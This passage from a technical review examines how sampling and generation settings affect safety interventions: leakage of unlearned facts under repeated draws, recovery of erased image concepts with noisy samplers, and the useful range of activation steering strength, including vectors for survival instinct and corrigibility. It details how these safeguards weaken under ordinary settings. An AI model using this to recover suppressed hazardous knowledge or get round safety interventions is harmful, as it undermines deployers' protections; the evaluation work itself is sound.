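where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two leaks among 200 responses, for example, give an estimate of 54% at k = 64. When they repeated the evaluation of one model 25 times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the average stayed below 0.7 points.

The TOFU evaluation used 400 questions about 20 invented authors, and a separate language model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. The next table gives leak@k for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at T = 1 and top-p = 1. "Original" is the model before unlearning, and "retrained" is a model trained without the data about those authors. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are other unlearning methods, and PMC trains the model on whichever of its own responses a preference model favours.

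| Model | 1 draw | 8 draws | 64 draws | 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 84.4% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 78.6% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 69.2% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 48.0% | 60.2% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 4.7% | 12.3% | 14.9% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 38.0% | 56.5% | 62.2% |

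RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method. After an initial round of unlearning, it samples 20 responses to each question that the model should forget, then trains again with the leaking responses added to the training data. It does this for three rounds. It therefore suppresses paraphrases and rare answers that training on a single wording misses. The same automatic metric is used to find leaks during training and to grade the final model, so RULE's low score could partly come from leaks worded in ways that the metric fails to recognise.

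RULE's advantage was smaller on MUSE-News, a set of questions about BBC articles scored by how many of the answer's keywords appear. Its score rose from 0.15 with one draw to 0.68 with 128, while NPO's rose from 0.23 to 0.94. On questions that the model should still answer, the score fell from 0.32 before unlearning to 0.20 after RULE.

As a different remedy, Scholten and colleagues had added a term to NPO that makes the model more deterministic on questions it should forget, and set the temperature to zero whenever the model was confident. This reduced leakage in their tests. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested NPO with the added term and measured leakage of 24.6% at one draw and 76.4% at 128, slightly worse than NPO alone. Making a model more deterministic helps only if its most likely answer is wrong, and this version already leaked on 25.2% of questions under greedy decoding.

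#### Changes in ranking

Reisizadeh and colleagues report that methods keep the same ranking across settings in almost all their tests. But in their TOFU table, LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO at 64 draws and more at 128. LoUK resembles model A above, with rare leaks spread over many questions, while BLUR-NPO has more frequent leaks on fewer questions.

The growth curve is hard to extrapolate. The paper summarises the leak rate after k draws as 1 − (1 − L)k^(−γ), where L is the leak rate at one draw and a smaller γ means slower growth. At 128 draws, this formula gives 73% for NPO, close to the measured 74.5%, but only 52% for LoUK, where the measured rate was 60.2%.

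*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) later reported a larger reversal on TOFU. With a single output, RMU leaked slightly less than NPO (17.4% compared with 18.6%), but over 64 draws RMU leaked on 96.7% of questions and NPO on 75.9%. RMU's rate was even higher than the original model's 84.3%, possibly because disturbing the activations spreads probability over many answers, including the correct one. The paper's new method, PARS, leaked on 73.7%. The paper's introduction describes this as a reduction of 82.7%, but the fall from 84.3% is only about 13%.

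### Why top-p mattered more than temperature

With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly flat as the number of draws grew, even at T = 1, but it rose clearly at T = 0.2 and top-p = 1. Top-p therefore mattered more than temperature, whereas Jiang and colleagues and the PreSafe paper had found the opposite for harmful requests.

Part of the explanation is that 0.2 is an extreme value. Whenever the most probable token has a probability of at least 20%, the sampler keeps only that token. Sampling therefore behaves almost like greedy decoding, and the 128 draws give much the same response.

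Drawing many samples can also make up for a low temperature, but not for a token the sampler has removed. Suppose a wrong answer leads the correct one by g = 0.5. At T = 1, the model leaks the correct answer on 38% of draws. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 cuts this to 7.6%, but the chance of at least one leak in ten draws is still 55%. With top-p = 0.2, the sampler removes the correct answer, so the model never leaks it, however many draws are taken. The studies of harmful requests used averages or five responses per prompt, where rare tokens matter less. A harmful answer can also begin in many ways, so removing a few unlikely tokens may leave many others.

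The TOFU result therefore does not show that common top-p values such as 0.9 or 0.95 prevent leaks. It also holds less well on MUSE-News, where raising the temperature increased leakage even at top-p = 0.2. On both benchmarks, scores on questions the models should still answer barely changed across these settings, so a deployer who chose a high top-p would see no obvious loss of quality.

### The retrained model as a control

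The retrained model never saw the data about the 20 authors, yet it scored 62.2% at 128 draws. Some answers are easy to guess, such as the language an author writes in. On a MUSE-News question about which number would replace bus route 666, the retrained model also produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 draws. Errors by the automatic judge may add to the score. A high leak@k is therefore not enough to show that a model remembers anything.

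The original model is the matched control for the safety gain. The retrained model shows how much leakage would remain if unlearning worked perfectly, so unlearning should remove the original model's leakage above that level. The next table gives these differences for NPO in percentage points.

| | Greedy | 1 draw | 8 draws | 64 draws | 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original minus retrained | 26.0 | 11.9 | 25.5 | 27.9 | 26.4 |
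| NPO minus retrained | 10.7 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| Share of the excess that NPO removed | 59% | 69% | 62% | 54% | 53% |

By this measure NPO gets worse with more draws, but far less than the rise from 20.6% to 74.5% suggests. It removed somewhat more than half of the excess at every setting, and the removal was already visibly incomplete under greedy decoding. NPO looked better with a single sampled draw than with greedy decoding, mainly because the retrained model's score rose from 8.3% to about 17%.

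NPO's average leak rate was similar under greedy decoding (19.0%) and for single sampled draws (20.5% in the same comparison), but sampling changed which questions leaked. Questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked on 10.7% of sampled draws, and questions that leaked under greedy decoding did so again on only 62.4%. As with refusals, these opposite changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

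Leak@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the k responses. An attacker can realistically do this for a password by trying each one. For a private fact that nobody can check, 128 responses with many different answers may reveal little, and the share of responses that are correct is more informative. On that measure, NPO was only 3.7 points above the retrained model.

#### Scores below the control

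BLUR-NPO, LoUK, PMC and RULE all leaked less than the retrained model at every number of draws in the table. This is good if the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, but the strictest standard of unlearning requires a match with the retrained model, so leaking too little is also an error. A model that avoids one answer more often than chance would predict may also reveal that this answer is special.

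In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) studied such overshooting in small models that they had taught invented facts. Gradient ascent and NPO tended to make the forgotten facts much less probable than in a retrained reference model. The log-probability of individual facts also differed between retraining runs, by up to 0.93 nats (natural-log units) at the 90th percentile. The retrained model is therefore a noisy control, and LoUK's two-point difference from it at 128 draws could be smaller than the difference between two retraining runs.

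They also found that a model can match the reference on the wordings used in training and still retain the facts. On new paraphrases of the facts meant to be forgotten, models that looked adequate on the training wordings had a log-loss 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned. Sampling more answers to the same question does not replace testing it with other wordings.

#### Guessing in multiple-choice tests

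Guessing distorts leak@k even more on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge with four options per question. A model that picks at random on every draw has a 25% chance of being right on any one draw and a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten, so accuracy that rises with the number of draws is weak evidence of a leak.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that NPO's accuracy on the biology questions stayed at 26% for any number of draws, which implies that the model kept choosing the same options. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that gradient ascent and NPO leave very little randomness in the first token, which probably explains the repetition. When the NPO model had to write its own answers, it produced gibberish or placeholders and scored zero for leakage, a score that reflects damage to the model as much as successful forgetting. RMU's written answers leaked almost nothing when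 temperature and top-p were both 0.2, but when both were 1, they leaked more as the number of draws increased.

### Ordinary settings and larger models

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, at settings closer to normal use (temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95). They drew five responses to each question whose answer a model seemed to have forgotten after unlearning, and counted the answer as recovered if at least one response was correct. The table gives the recovery rates on single-fact questions for three of the methods.

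| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4% | 18.0% | 82.6% |
| NPO | 49.2% | 29.8% | 39.0% |
| PALU | 4.0% | 51.8% | 30.3% |

Across the six methods, the rates ranged from 4.0% to 96.0%, with no consistent trend by model size. PALU, which flattens the probabilities of the top tokens at the start of a sensitive answer, had the lowest rate. On the model where it reached that rate, PALU also halved the score on a reasoning test.

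Leaks therefore do not require extreme settings or very small models, but the recovery rates probably overstate how much knowledge the models retain. Qian and colleagues tested only questions whose answers the models seemed to have forgotten, so sampling could add correct answers but not remove any. A model never trained on the facts would also get some answers right by guessing. Measuring how many would require a control model retrained without those facts. This is practical for TOFU because its invented authors are added in a short round of extra training. But many of Qian and colleagues' questions concern real people and places covered in pretraining, so a control would require repeating pretraining without those facts.

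## Guidance scale in diffusion models

The guidance scale in an image diffusion model changes the noise estimate at every denoising step, whereas temperature and top-p change how software samples from a language model's computed probabilities. Safety guidance changes the same noise estimate. A deployer who raises the prompt guidance scale to make images follow the prompt more closely may therefore also change how well a safety intervention works, even if the intervention's strength setting stays the same.

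### Prompt guidance and negative guidance

Under classifier-free guidance, the network estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. One network can do both because developers occasionally replace the caption with an empty one during training. The sampler, the routine that removes the noise, then uses

ε(empty) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(empty)],

where ε is a noise estimate and s is the prompt guidance scale. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in this form, with s of at least 1. At s = 1 the empty-prompt terms cancel, leaving only the estimate with the prompt, and larger values overshoot it. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, as *Generative Models* (2026) points out.

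Negative guidance uses the same arithmetic to push an image away from something. The network makes a third estimate, for a text that names the unwanted concept, and the sampler subtracts a multiple of the difference that this text makes:

− L × [ε(unwanted) − ε(empty)].

Here L is the safety guidance scale.

### A one-dimensional example

This example is a simplification, because a real noise estimate contains thousands of numbers that change from step to step. Suppose that only one direction matters, the one towards the unwanted concept. The prompt contributes a along it and the safety term contributes b, so the net push towards the concept is

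s × a − L × b.

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, L must be 3.75 to cancel the prompt's push at s = 7.5, and 7.5 to cancel it at s = 15. If a developer tests at s = 7.5 with L = 3.75 and a deployer then doubles s without changing L, the result is a net push of 3.75 towards the concept.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* subtracts its safety term inside the brackets, so s multiplies it too. The net push is then s × (a − L × b), and L = 0.5 is enough at any s. The table compares the two arrangements, and positive numbers mean a push towards the concept.

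| Prompt guidance s | Safety term outside, L = 3.75 | Safety term inside, L = 0.5 | Safety term inside, L = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.25 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 0 | 1.5 |

Placing the term inside the brackets makes the required strength independent of s, but the effect of an error still depends on s. If L is slightly too low, the remaining push grows with s, as the last column shows. The side effect on harmless prompts grows too. For a prompt with a = 0, the inside term with L = 0.5 pushes the image away from the concept by 3.75 at s = 7.5 and by 7.5 at s = 15, while the outside term pushes it away by 3.75 at every s. Safe Latent Diffusion limits this side effect by acting only on the parts of the estimate that point towards its list of concepts.

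*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) describes a simpler approach that replaces the empty-prompt estimate in the guidance formula with the estimate for the unwanted concept. Many image tools offer this as a "negative prompt". In the example, the net push becomes s × a − (s − 1) × b. There is no L to set, so s controls the strength of both the prompt and the protection, and the protection disappears at s = 1.

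### Safe Latent Diffusion's presets

Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists four preset strengths for Safe Latent Diffusion (weak, medium, strong and max) and shows deployers how to edit the text that describes the unsafe concepts. The presets vary more than one setting. In eval-learn, a tool for testing concept erasure, choosing a preset overrides both the safety scale (5,000 by default) and the number of denoising steps to skip before safety guidance starts.

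In the original experiments, *Safe Latent Diffusion* reduced inappropriate images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 more than filtering the training data reduced them in version 2. Combining the two methods worked best. The paper also reports the expected maximum inappropriateness over 10 to 200 generations, which, like leak@k, measures the worst outputs rather than the average.

Later tests with adversarial prompts were much less favourable. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran three of the presets on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that other researchers had optimised to produce nudity, and used an automatic detector to judge the images. To measure side effects, they compared images of ordinary scenes made with each preset to those from the unmodified model, using FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images. A higher FID means the intervention changed harmless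 images more. FID tends to be high when calculated from only 1,000 images, as it was here, so the differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

| | P4D prompts | UnlearnAtk prompts | MMA-Diffusion prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| Medium | 90.7% | 68.3% | 94.5% | 57.1 |
| Strong | 91.4% | 58.5% | 91.3% | 58.5 |
| Max | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 62.6 |

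On these three sets, the medium preset had no clear benefit, and the max preset improved safety by only 6 to 15 points. These results are consistent with the original ones, because the original test prompts were not optimised against the model. However, they show that even the strongest setting a developer provides may be too weak for a different kind of prompt.

### Sweeps of newer safety scales

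Concept Removal Guidance, Choi and colleagues' own method, replaces the fixed L with a correction that depends on the image. At each step, it estimates how strongly the unwanted concept is present from how closely the noise estimates align with the direction towards that concept. The sampler makes a correction only if this estimate exceeds a threshold, subtracting the concept's direction in proportion to the excess, multiplied by a scale. The method therefore has at least two strength settings, the threshold and the scale. The next table shows the results on the MMA-Diffusion prompts when Choi and colleagues varied one setting at a time.

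| Scale | Threshold | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 30 | 41.7% | 32.5 |
| 1.8 | 30 | 16.4% | 36.1 |
| 2.2 | 30 | 8.3% | 40.4 |
| 1.8 | 45 | 21.4% | 31.2 |
| 1.8 | 15 | 13.4% | 42.5 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 7.9% | 52.1 |

Raising the scale from 1.4 to 2.2 increased the safety gain from 53 to 87 points. Most of that improvement came in the first half of the range, while the second half raised FID slightly more. The scale and the threshold are not interchangeable, since raising the scale gave an attack success of about 8% at an FID of 40, while lowering the threshold gave about the same attack success at an FID of 52. The first row is also worse on both measures than the fourth, which has a higher scale and a higher threshold. Varying only the scale would have missed that combination, so sweeping one strength setting doesn't necessarily find the best trade-offs between attack success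 and FID.

Raising a nominal strength setting may even weaken an intervention. Choi and colleagues also tested Dynamic Negative Guidance, which sets its weight from the estimated probability that the unwanted concept is present. In one configuration, raising its scale from 1 to 10 increased attack success on the same prompts from 72.8% to 87.6%. They explain that the estimated probability stayed too low for the guidance to have much effect, which accounts for the lack of improvement but not for the increase. Changing another setting, which controls how sharply the method estimates that probability, did reduce attack success.

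#### When quality appears not to change

Choi and Yoon report a sweep in which stronger safety guidance does not seem to reduce image quality. Their method, VESFlow, is for flow-matching models, which predict a velocity from noise towards an image and can finish in a few steps. At each step, VESFlow predicts the finished image, uses a classifier to score how unsafe it looks, and adjusts the velocity to lower that score. On the FLUX model with eight steps and 79 adversarial nudity prompts, attack success fell from 63.3% at a guidance scale of 0.01 to 26.6% at 1 and 17.7% at 2. FID, a measure of image quality, stayed between 62.0 and 62.3, compared with 62.3 for the unguided model.

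This FID is not comparable with Choi and colleagues' figures. The unguided model scores 62.3, so the FID can't be a distance from that model's own images. It also stays flat largely because a filter compares each prompt with a list of unsafe words and skips the intervention when the similarity is low. Most of the harmless prompts in the test therefore ran without safety guidance. When Choi and Yoon removed the filter, FID rose to 63.6 at a scale of 1 and 67.5 at a scale of 3. The filter also has its own threshold, and a sweep of the guidance scale alone would not show its effect. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 increased attack success from 26.6% to 54.4%, compared with 64.6% with no intervention.

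FID on ordinary prompts can also miss damage to images from the prompts that the intervention acts on. Choi and Yoon tested another method, Differential Vector Erasure, which steers images towards a safe substitute concept. Raising its strength from 1 to 1.5 cut attack success on the nudity prompts from 41.8% to 29.1%. But the images also suited their prompts less well, with their score from a model that predicts human preferences falling from 0.261 to 0.220. Completely unrelated images scored 0.218. At the higher strength, the method's FID on ordinary prompts was 61.2, slightly better than the unguided model's. Much of the extra safety may have come from producing images that didn't match the request, which is similar to over-refusal in language models.

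The right strength also depended on the concept. A strength of 1.5 removed nudity, but for one violence prompt it turned the picture into an unrelated outdoor scene. At a strength of 1, the method replaced a gun with something like a branch and kept more of what the prompt asked for.

#### Guidance for text diffusion

Diffusion models can also write text. They start from a sequence of masked tokens and fill it in over many steps. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, steer this process away from a collection of 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts. For each masked position, let p be the model's probability for a token and u its probability according to the unsafe texts, with more weight on those that resemble the current draft. The method replaces log p with

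log p + β × (log p − log u),

and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The weight β is a safety scale multiplied by a measure of how well the draft matches the unsafe texts.

The expression equals (1 + β) log p − β log u. The first term alone is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + β), so β = 1 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. Where the unsafe texts make no token more likely than another, the intervention only lowers the temperature. Part of any measured gain could therefore come from less random sampling rather than from avoiding unsafe text. Running the control at a lower temperature would help separate the two effects.

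Guidance modestly reduced unsafe responses to toxic prompts, from 38.4% to 32.6% on the MDLM model and from 19.8% to 14.8% on the larger LLaDA. Beyond a point that depended on the configuration, raising the safety scale brought no benefit or made the output less safe. Yusuf and colleagues attribute this to disruption of the denoising process. They got the best results by applying the guidance only in about the first quarter of the steps.

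Against an attack designed for text diffusion, the method cut the success rate on an instruction-tuned LLaDA from 45.6% to 29.6%. That table reports the configuration with the lowest attack success for each defence, which overstates the benefit because a deployer would have to choose the configuration in advance. On ordinary jailbreak prompts, attack success as scored by the judge barely changed (4.6% to 4.2%), but refusals fell from 87.4% to 6.6%. The model may have been giving harmless answers or producing poor text instead of refusing, and these rates don't show which.

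#### The setting these sweeps leave out

None of these sweeps varies the prompt guidance scale. Choi and Yoon fix it at 3.5, and Choi and colleagues apply classifier-free guidance but vary only the settings of the safety methods. Yusuf and colleagues vary the safety scale while holding the text models' temperature and number of steps fixed. The sweeps therefore show how H1, the harm rate with the intervention, changes with the intervention's strength at one generation setting, but they do not test the prediction that L must rise with s.

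It is also unclear whether the one-dimensional example applies to the newer methods. Choi and colleagues define their correction for the estimate made with the prompt alone, and their formula does not include s, so its behaviour at a higher s depends on how the software combines it with prompt guidance. An adaptive correction could increase to match a higher s only if it measured the concept's presence in the guided estimate rather than the unguided one. FLUX does not use explicit classifier-free guidance, so s × a does not literally describe how its guidance setting works.

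### Samplers and step counts

The sampler is also a generation setting. Some samplers add fresh noise after each denoising step, while deterministic ones follow a single path from the starting noise. Choi and colleagues tested several interventions and the matched control with both kinds of sampler. TraSCE, another guidance method, uses gradients to steer the image.

| | P4D, noisy sampler | P4D, deterministic | MMA-Diffusion, noisy sampler | MMA-Diffusion, deterministic |
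|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 85.4% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 97.2% |
| Fixed negative guidance | 33.8% | 29.8% | 45.3% | 59.8% |
| TraSCE | 29.1% | 13.9% | 49.0% | 55.4% |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 2.0% | 16.4% | 9.9% |

With the deterministic sampler, the safety gain from fixed negative guidance rose from 52 to 66 points on the P4D prompts but fell from 50 to 37 on the MMA-Diffusion prompts. The gain rose on P4D mostly because the control became easier to attack, and it fell on MMA-Diffusion because the intervention let more harmful images through. TraSCE also improved on one set and got worse on the other, so neither sampler is safer in general. If the researchers retuned any strengths for the deterministic sampler, that would explain part of the difference.

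The number of steps matters most for methods that rely on many small corrections. One such method, Safety-Guided Flow, normally acts only in the first 20% of the process. Choi and Yoon point out that with four steps, no step falls in this window, so the intervention does nothing even when it is switched on. They therefore extended the window to the full process for the four-step model. By contrast, attacks succeeded more often against VESFlow as the number of steps increased, while some of the older methods improved. VESFlow still remained the safest in their tests.

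Porting a method to a few-step model can reverse its effect. Safety-Guided Flow adds noise back after each correction, and its published code does this differently for different base models. On FLUX with eight steps, attack success was 64.6% without the intervention, 81.0% with the noisiest convention, 72.2% with a less noisy one and 60.8% with no added noise. With only 79 prompts, only the 81.0% result clearly differs from the control. Choi and Yoon's explanation is that a short process, unlike a long one, does not have time to absorb the added noise.

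### Concepts erased from the weights

The effect of the prompt guidance scale, the sampler and the number of steps on an erased concept should depend on what the erasure did to the model. Lu and colleagues distinguish avoidance, which steers the model away from a concept, from removal, which destroys its ability to generate the concept. They trace the difference to the role of the prompt. Under avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, while under removal it still points towards the concept but the model produces something nearby.

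The images that replace an erased concept support the distinction between removal and avoidance. As the erasure gets stronger, gradient ascent tends to produce one consistent substitute, as expected if the prompt still guides the model toward something specific. ESD-x and a related version, ESD-u, produce more varied images, closer to what the model generates without a prompt. However, some methods look like removal in one test and avoidance in another.

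The one-dimensional example suggests that the effect of changing s depends on how the erasure works. Under avoidance, erasure shrinks a, the prompt's push towards the concept. If a falls from 0.5 to 0.02, the guided push at s = 7.5 falls from 3.75 to 0.15, and doubling s raises it only to 0.3. But if the erasure does not affect a differently worded prompt, that prompt's a may still be close to 0.5, and a higher s would amplify it fully. Under removal, a stays large but the model has little left to draw in that direction, so a higher s should produce a more uniform substitute or a distorted image rather than the erased concept. Lu and colleagues did not vary s, so their experiments do not test these predictions.

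The experiments tested the sampler. If the model can still draw the erased concept, random noise may push an image off the path that avoids it, and the concept may reappear. Noise should make little difference if the model can no longer draw the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept after three kinds of erasure. UCE edits the layers that connect the prompt to the image.

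| Sampling | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
| DDIM with ordinary noise | 13.8% | 20.6% | 18.3% |
| DDPM, a standard noisy sampler | 13.0% | 20.4% | 16.9% |
| Extra noise, best of 24 images | 27.7% | 30.7% | 21.9% |

The middle rows are the most relevant to deployment because they involve no attack or unusual settings. A developer who tested only with the deterministic sampler would conclude that the concept was gone, but it could return if a deployer switched to another standard sampler. The comparison omits the unedited model, so it shows the rise in H1 but not exactly how much of the safety gain is lost.

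The last row combines extra noise with repeated sampling. If each image had a 20% chance of showing the concept, whatever the prompt, at least one of 24 images would show it more than 99% of the time, but the observed rate for ESD-x was 30.7%. If the middle rows are rates for single images, the erased concept probably returns often for a few prompts and rarely for the rest. The extra noise may also have spoiled some images, or the automatic selection may have picked the wrong ones.

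Lu and colleagues also argue mathematically that noisy sampling gives a nonzero probability of recovering the concept. Their argument assumes that some trace of the concept survives in the model, and a nonzero probability can still be negligible, so the measured rates are much stronger evidence. Gradient ascent, which comes closer to removing the concept, stayed at 2.7% in the extra-noise test.

Changing the number of steps should matter less for erased models than for guidance, because every step uses the edited network and no correction has to build up. It might still matter with a noisy sampler, which adds noise more often when there are more steps. Lu and colleagues did not vary the total number of steps, but they did test when erasure takes effect. They ran the first few of 50 steps with the original model and the rest with the erased model. With ESD-x, the concept appeared in 37.8%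 of images after five steps with the original model and in 54.8% after ten. With gradient ascent, the figures were 1.1% and 3.2%. ESD-x therefore depends heavily on the first few steps, when the image takes its coarse shape. STEREO, which had resisted most of the other tests, went from 3.2% to 21.2%, so its apparent robustness also depended on using the erased model for those early steps.

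## Steering strength in language models

Activation steering changes a language model's internal activations, before temperature and top-p are applied. As with safety guidance in an image generator, its effect depends on its strength.

### Building a steering vector

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses a standard recipe called contrastive activation addition. It starts from questions with two opposite answers, for example one that declines a request and one that complies. Raj runs the model on both versions, records the activations at one layer where the answer appears, and subtracts one from the other. The steering vector is the average difference over N questions,

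v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour and h⁻ the activation for the opposite answer. Whatever the two versions share, such as the topic, largely cancels out. When the model runs, the software adds a multiple of the vector to the activations:

h′ = h + a × v.

The coefficient a is the strength setting. A positive value pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative value pushes it away.

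The refusal direction described earlier comes from prompts alone. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) computed its version from 720 malicious prompts by comparing those the model refused with those it answered.

### Relative strength

A coefficient has no meaning on its own, because steering vectors and activations both differ in length from one layer or model to another. Raj therefore reports a relative strength,

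η = |a| × m / r,

where m is the length of the steering vector and r the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. Suppose that the vector has a length of 4 and the activations a typical length of 20. A coefficient of 1 then gives a relative strength of 0.2. At a later layer, where the activations have a length of 80, the same coefficient gives only 0.05, and it takes a coefficient of 4 to get back to 0.2.

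Steering at the same relative strength can have different effects at different depths in the network. Raj steered four models at η = 0.2 at seven depths and measured how much a vector for one behaviour changed the others. The average change was 3.6 percentage points at about 42% of the way through the network, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. The direction of the vector matters even more. Raj's steering vectors changed the target behaviour by 12.4 points, while random vectors of the same length had almost no average effect on it.

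### The useful range

As the strength rises, steering usually goes through three stages. At low strength, the output barely changes. At moderate strength, the target behaviour changes and the model otherwise works normally. At high strength, the text breaks down into repetition or nonsense.

The two-option example from the discussion of temperature shows why the useful range of steering strength has a lower and an upper limit. Suppose each unit of strength raises g, the lead of "refuse" over "comply", by 4 on every prompt. Without steering, g is −2 for an attack and −6 for a harmless request.

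| Strength | Attack success, greedy | Attack success, T = 1 | Over-refusal, greedy | Over-refusal, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 88.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 73.1% | 0% | 0.7% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 26.9% | 0% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 11.9% | 0% | 11.9% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 4.7% | 0% | 26.9% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 0.7% | 100% | 73.1% |

Under greedy decoding, the measured rates of attack success and over-refusal are both zero at every strength between 0.5 and 1.5. At a temperature of 1, attack success falls below 5% only at strengths above 1.24, and over-refusal only at strengths below 0.76, so no strength keeps both below 5%. A range of strengths that works when a developer tests with greedy decoding may therefore shrink or disappear when a deployer samples the output.

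### Choosing a strength and confirming it

To find the useful range of strengths, a developer needs to measure the damage steering does as well as its intended effect. The developer then needs to run a fresh test of the chosen strength, since the best value in a sweep may have scored highest partly by luck. Raj's procedure includes both steps.

The study covers four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and seven behaviours: refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user), hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. The model chooses between two answers, and the effect of steering is the change in the probability it gives to the answer showing the behaviour.

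Raj first picks the layer where steering works best on validation questions, considering both directions. The best layers are 35% to 52% of the way through the network in three of the models, and 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5. At the chosen layer, Raj tests nine coefficients from −2 to 2. A coefficient qualifies only if the model's accuracy falls by no more than a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (common sense). The budget applies to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, so uncertainty counts against the coefficient. Raj takes the qualifying coefficient with the largest effect, or zero if no other qualifies.

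Raj then freezes the layer and the coefficient and repeats both measurements on new questions. The setting passes if the effect is still clearly above zero and the loss of accuracy is still within the allowed limit. If it fails, Raj does not choose another setting.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 combinations.

| Budget | Nonzero coefficient chosen | Survived both checks | Survivors among nonzero choices | Survivors among all 56 |
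|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The average effect on behaviour was nearly the same on the new questions (12.4 points) as on the validation questions (12.5 points). The accuracy requirement caused most of the failures. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect but only nine stayed within the budget. At 3 points, 48 of 55 kept their effect and 44 stayed within the budget.

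The tests may be too small to confirm that a setting stays within a 1-point budget. Suppose that steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The true loss is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.1 points on either side of the measured change, so a harmless setting would fail more often than it passed. Raj also notes that the low survival at this budget may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds. The results at 3 and 5 points are therefore better evidence about steering itself.

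The effect of the budget also varied by model. With a 1-point budget, four of Mistral's five nonzero settings survived, but none of Llama 2's three did. With a 3-point budget, Mistral had the lowest survival rate of the four models, at 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 had the highest, at 12 of 14.

#### Abilities outside the budget

Other abilities declined even when the models stayed within the budget on three tests. At the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points, more than three times the budget. This average is imprecise because it is based on 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 combinations show a clear fall individually. Perplexity on ordinary text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, rose by 6.6% on average and tended to rise more at higher relative strengths.

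The format of the tests may explain part of the gap. The three protected tests compare fixed answers, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution. Steering acts on every token of that solution, so small errors can build up. A developer who wants to protect written answers should therefore include a test that requires them.

#### From multiple choice to free text

Raj also had the models write answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, using greedy decoding and the 3-point settings. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, without being told which answers came from steered models.

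| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved in the intended direction both ways. Steering towards refusal gave a slightly lower refusal score than no steering, although it had raised the score in the multiple-choice tests. The difference of 0.11 is too small to show that steering made the models refuse less, but there is no sign that it made them refuse more. This is a serious failure for a safety intervention, because users receive written answers. The vector makes the model more likely to choose a refusal over a listed alternative, but that is evidently not enough to make it write one.

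The scores also leave out some of the worst output, because Raj excluded every prompt on which a steered or unsteered answer was still running after 4,096 tokens. All the unfinished answers came from Llama 3.1, seven of 24 when Raj steered it away from refusal and five of 24 when he steered it towards hallucination. Both settings had qualified under the 3-point budget, so multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal this problem.

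### Steering that targets harmful inputs

A fixed vector pushes harmless and harmful prompts equally hard, which limits how far anyone can raise its strength. In the two-option example at a temperature of 1, no strength of the fixed vector kept both error rates below 5%. If steering moved harmless requests only 5% as far as attacks, both rates would be below 5% at any strength from 1.24 to about 15. Several recent methods try to widen the useful range by steering harmless prompts less than harmful ones.

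#### AlphaSteer

Sheng and colleagues' method, AlphaSteer, replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + λ × Δh,

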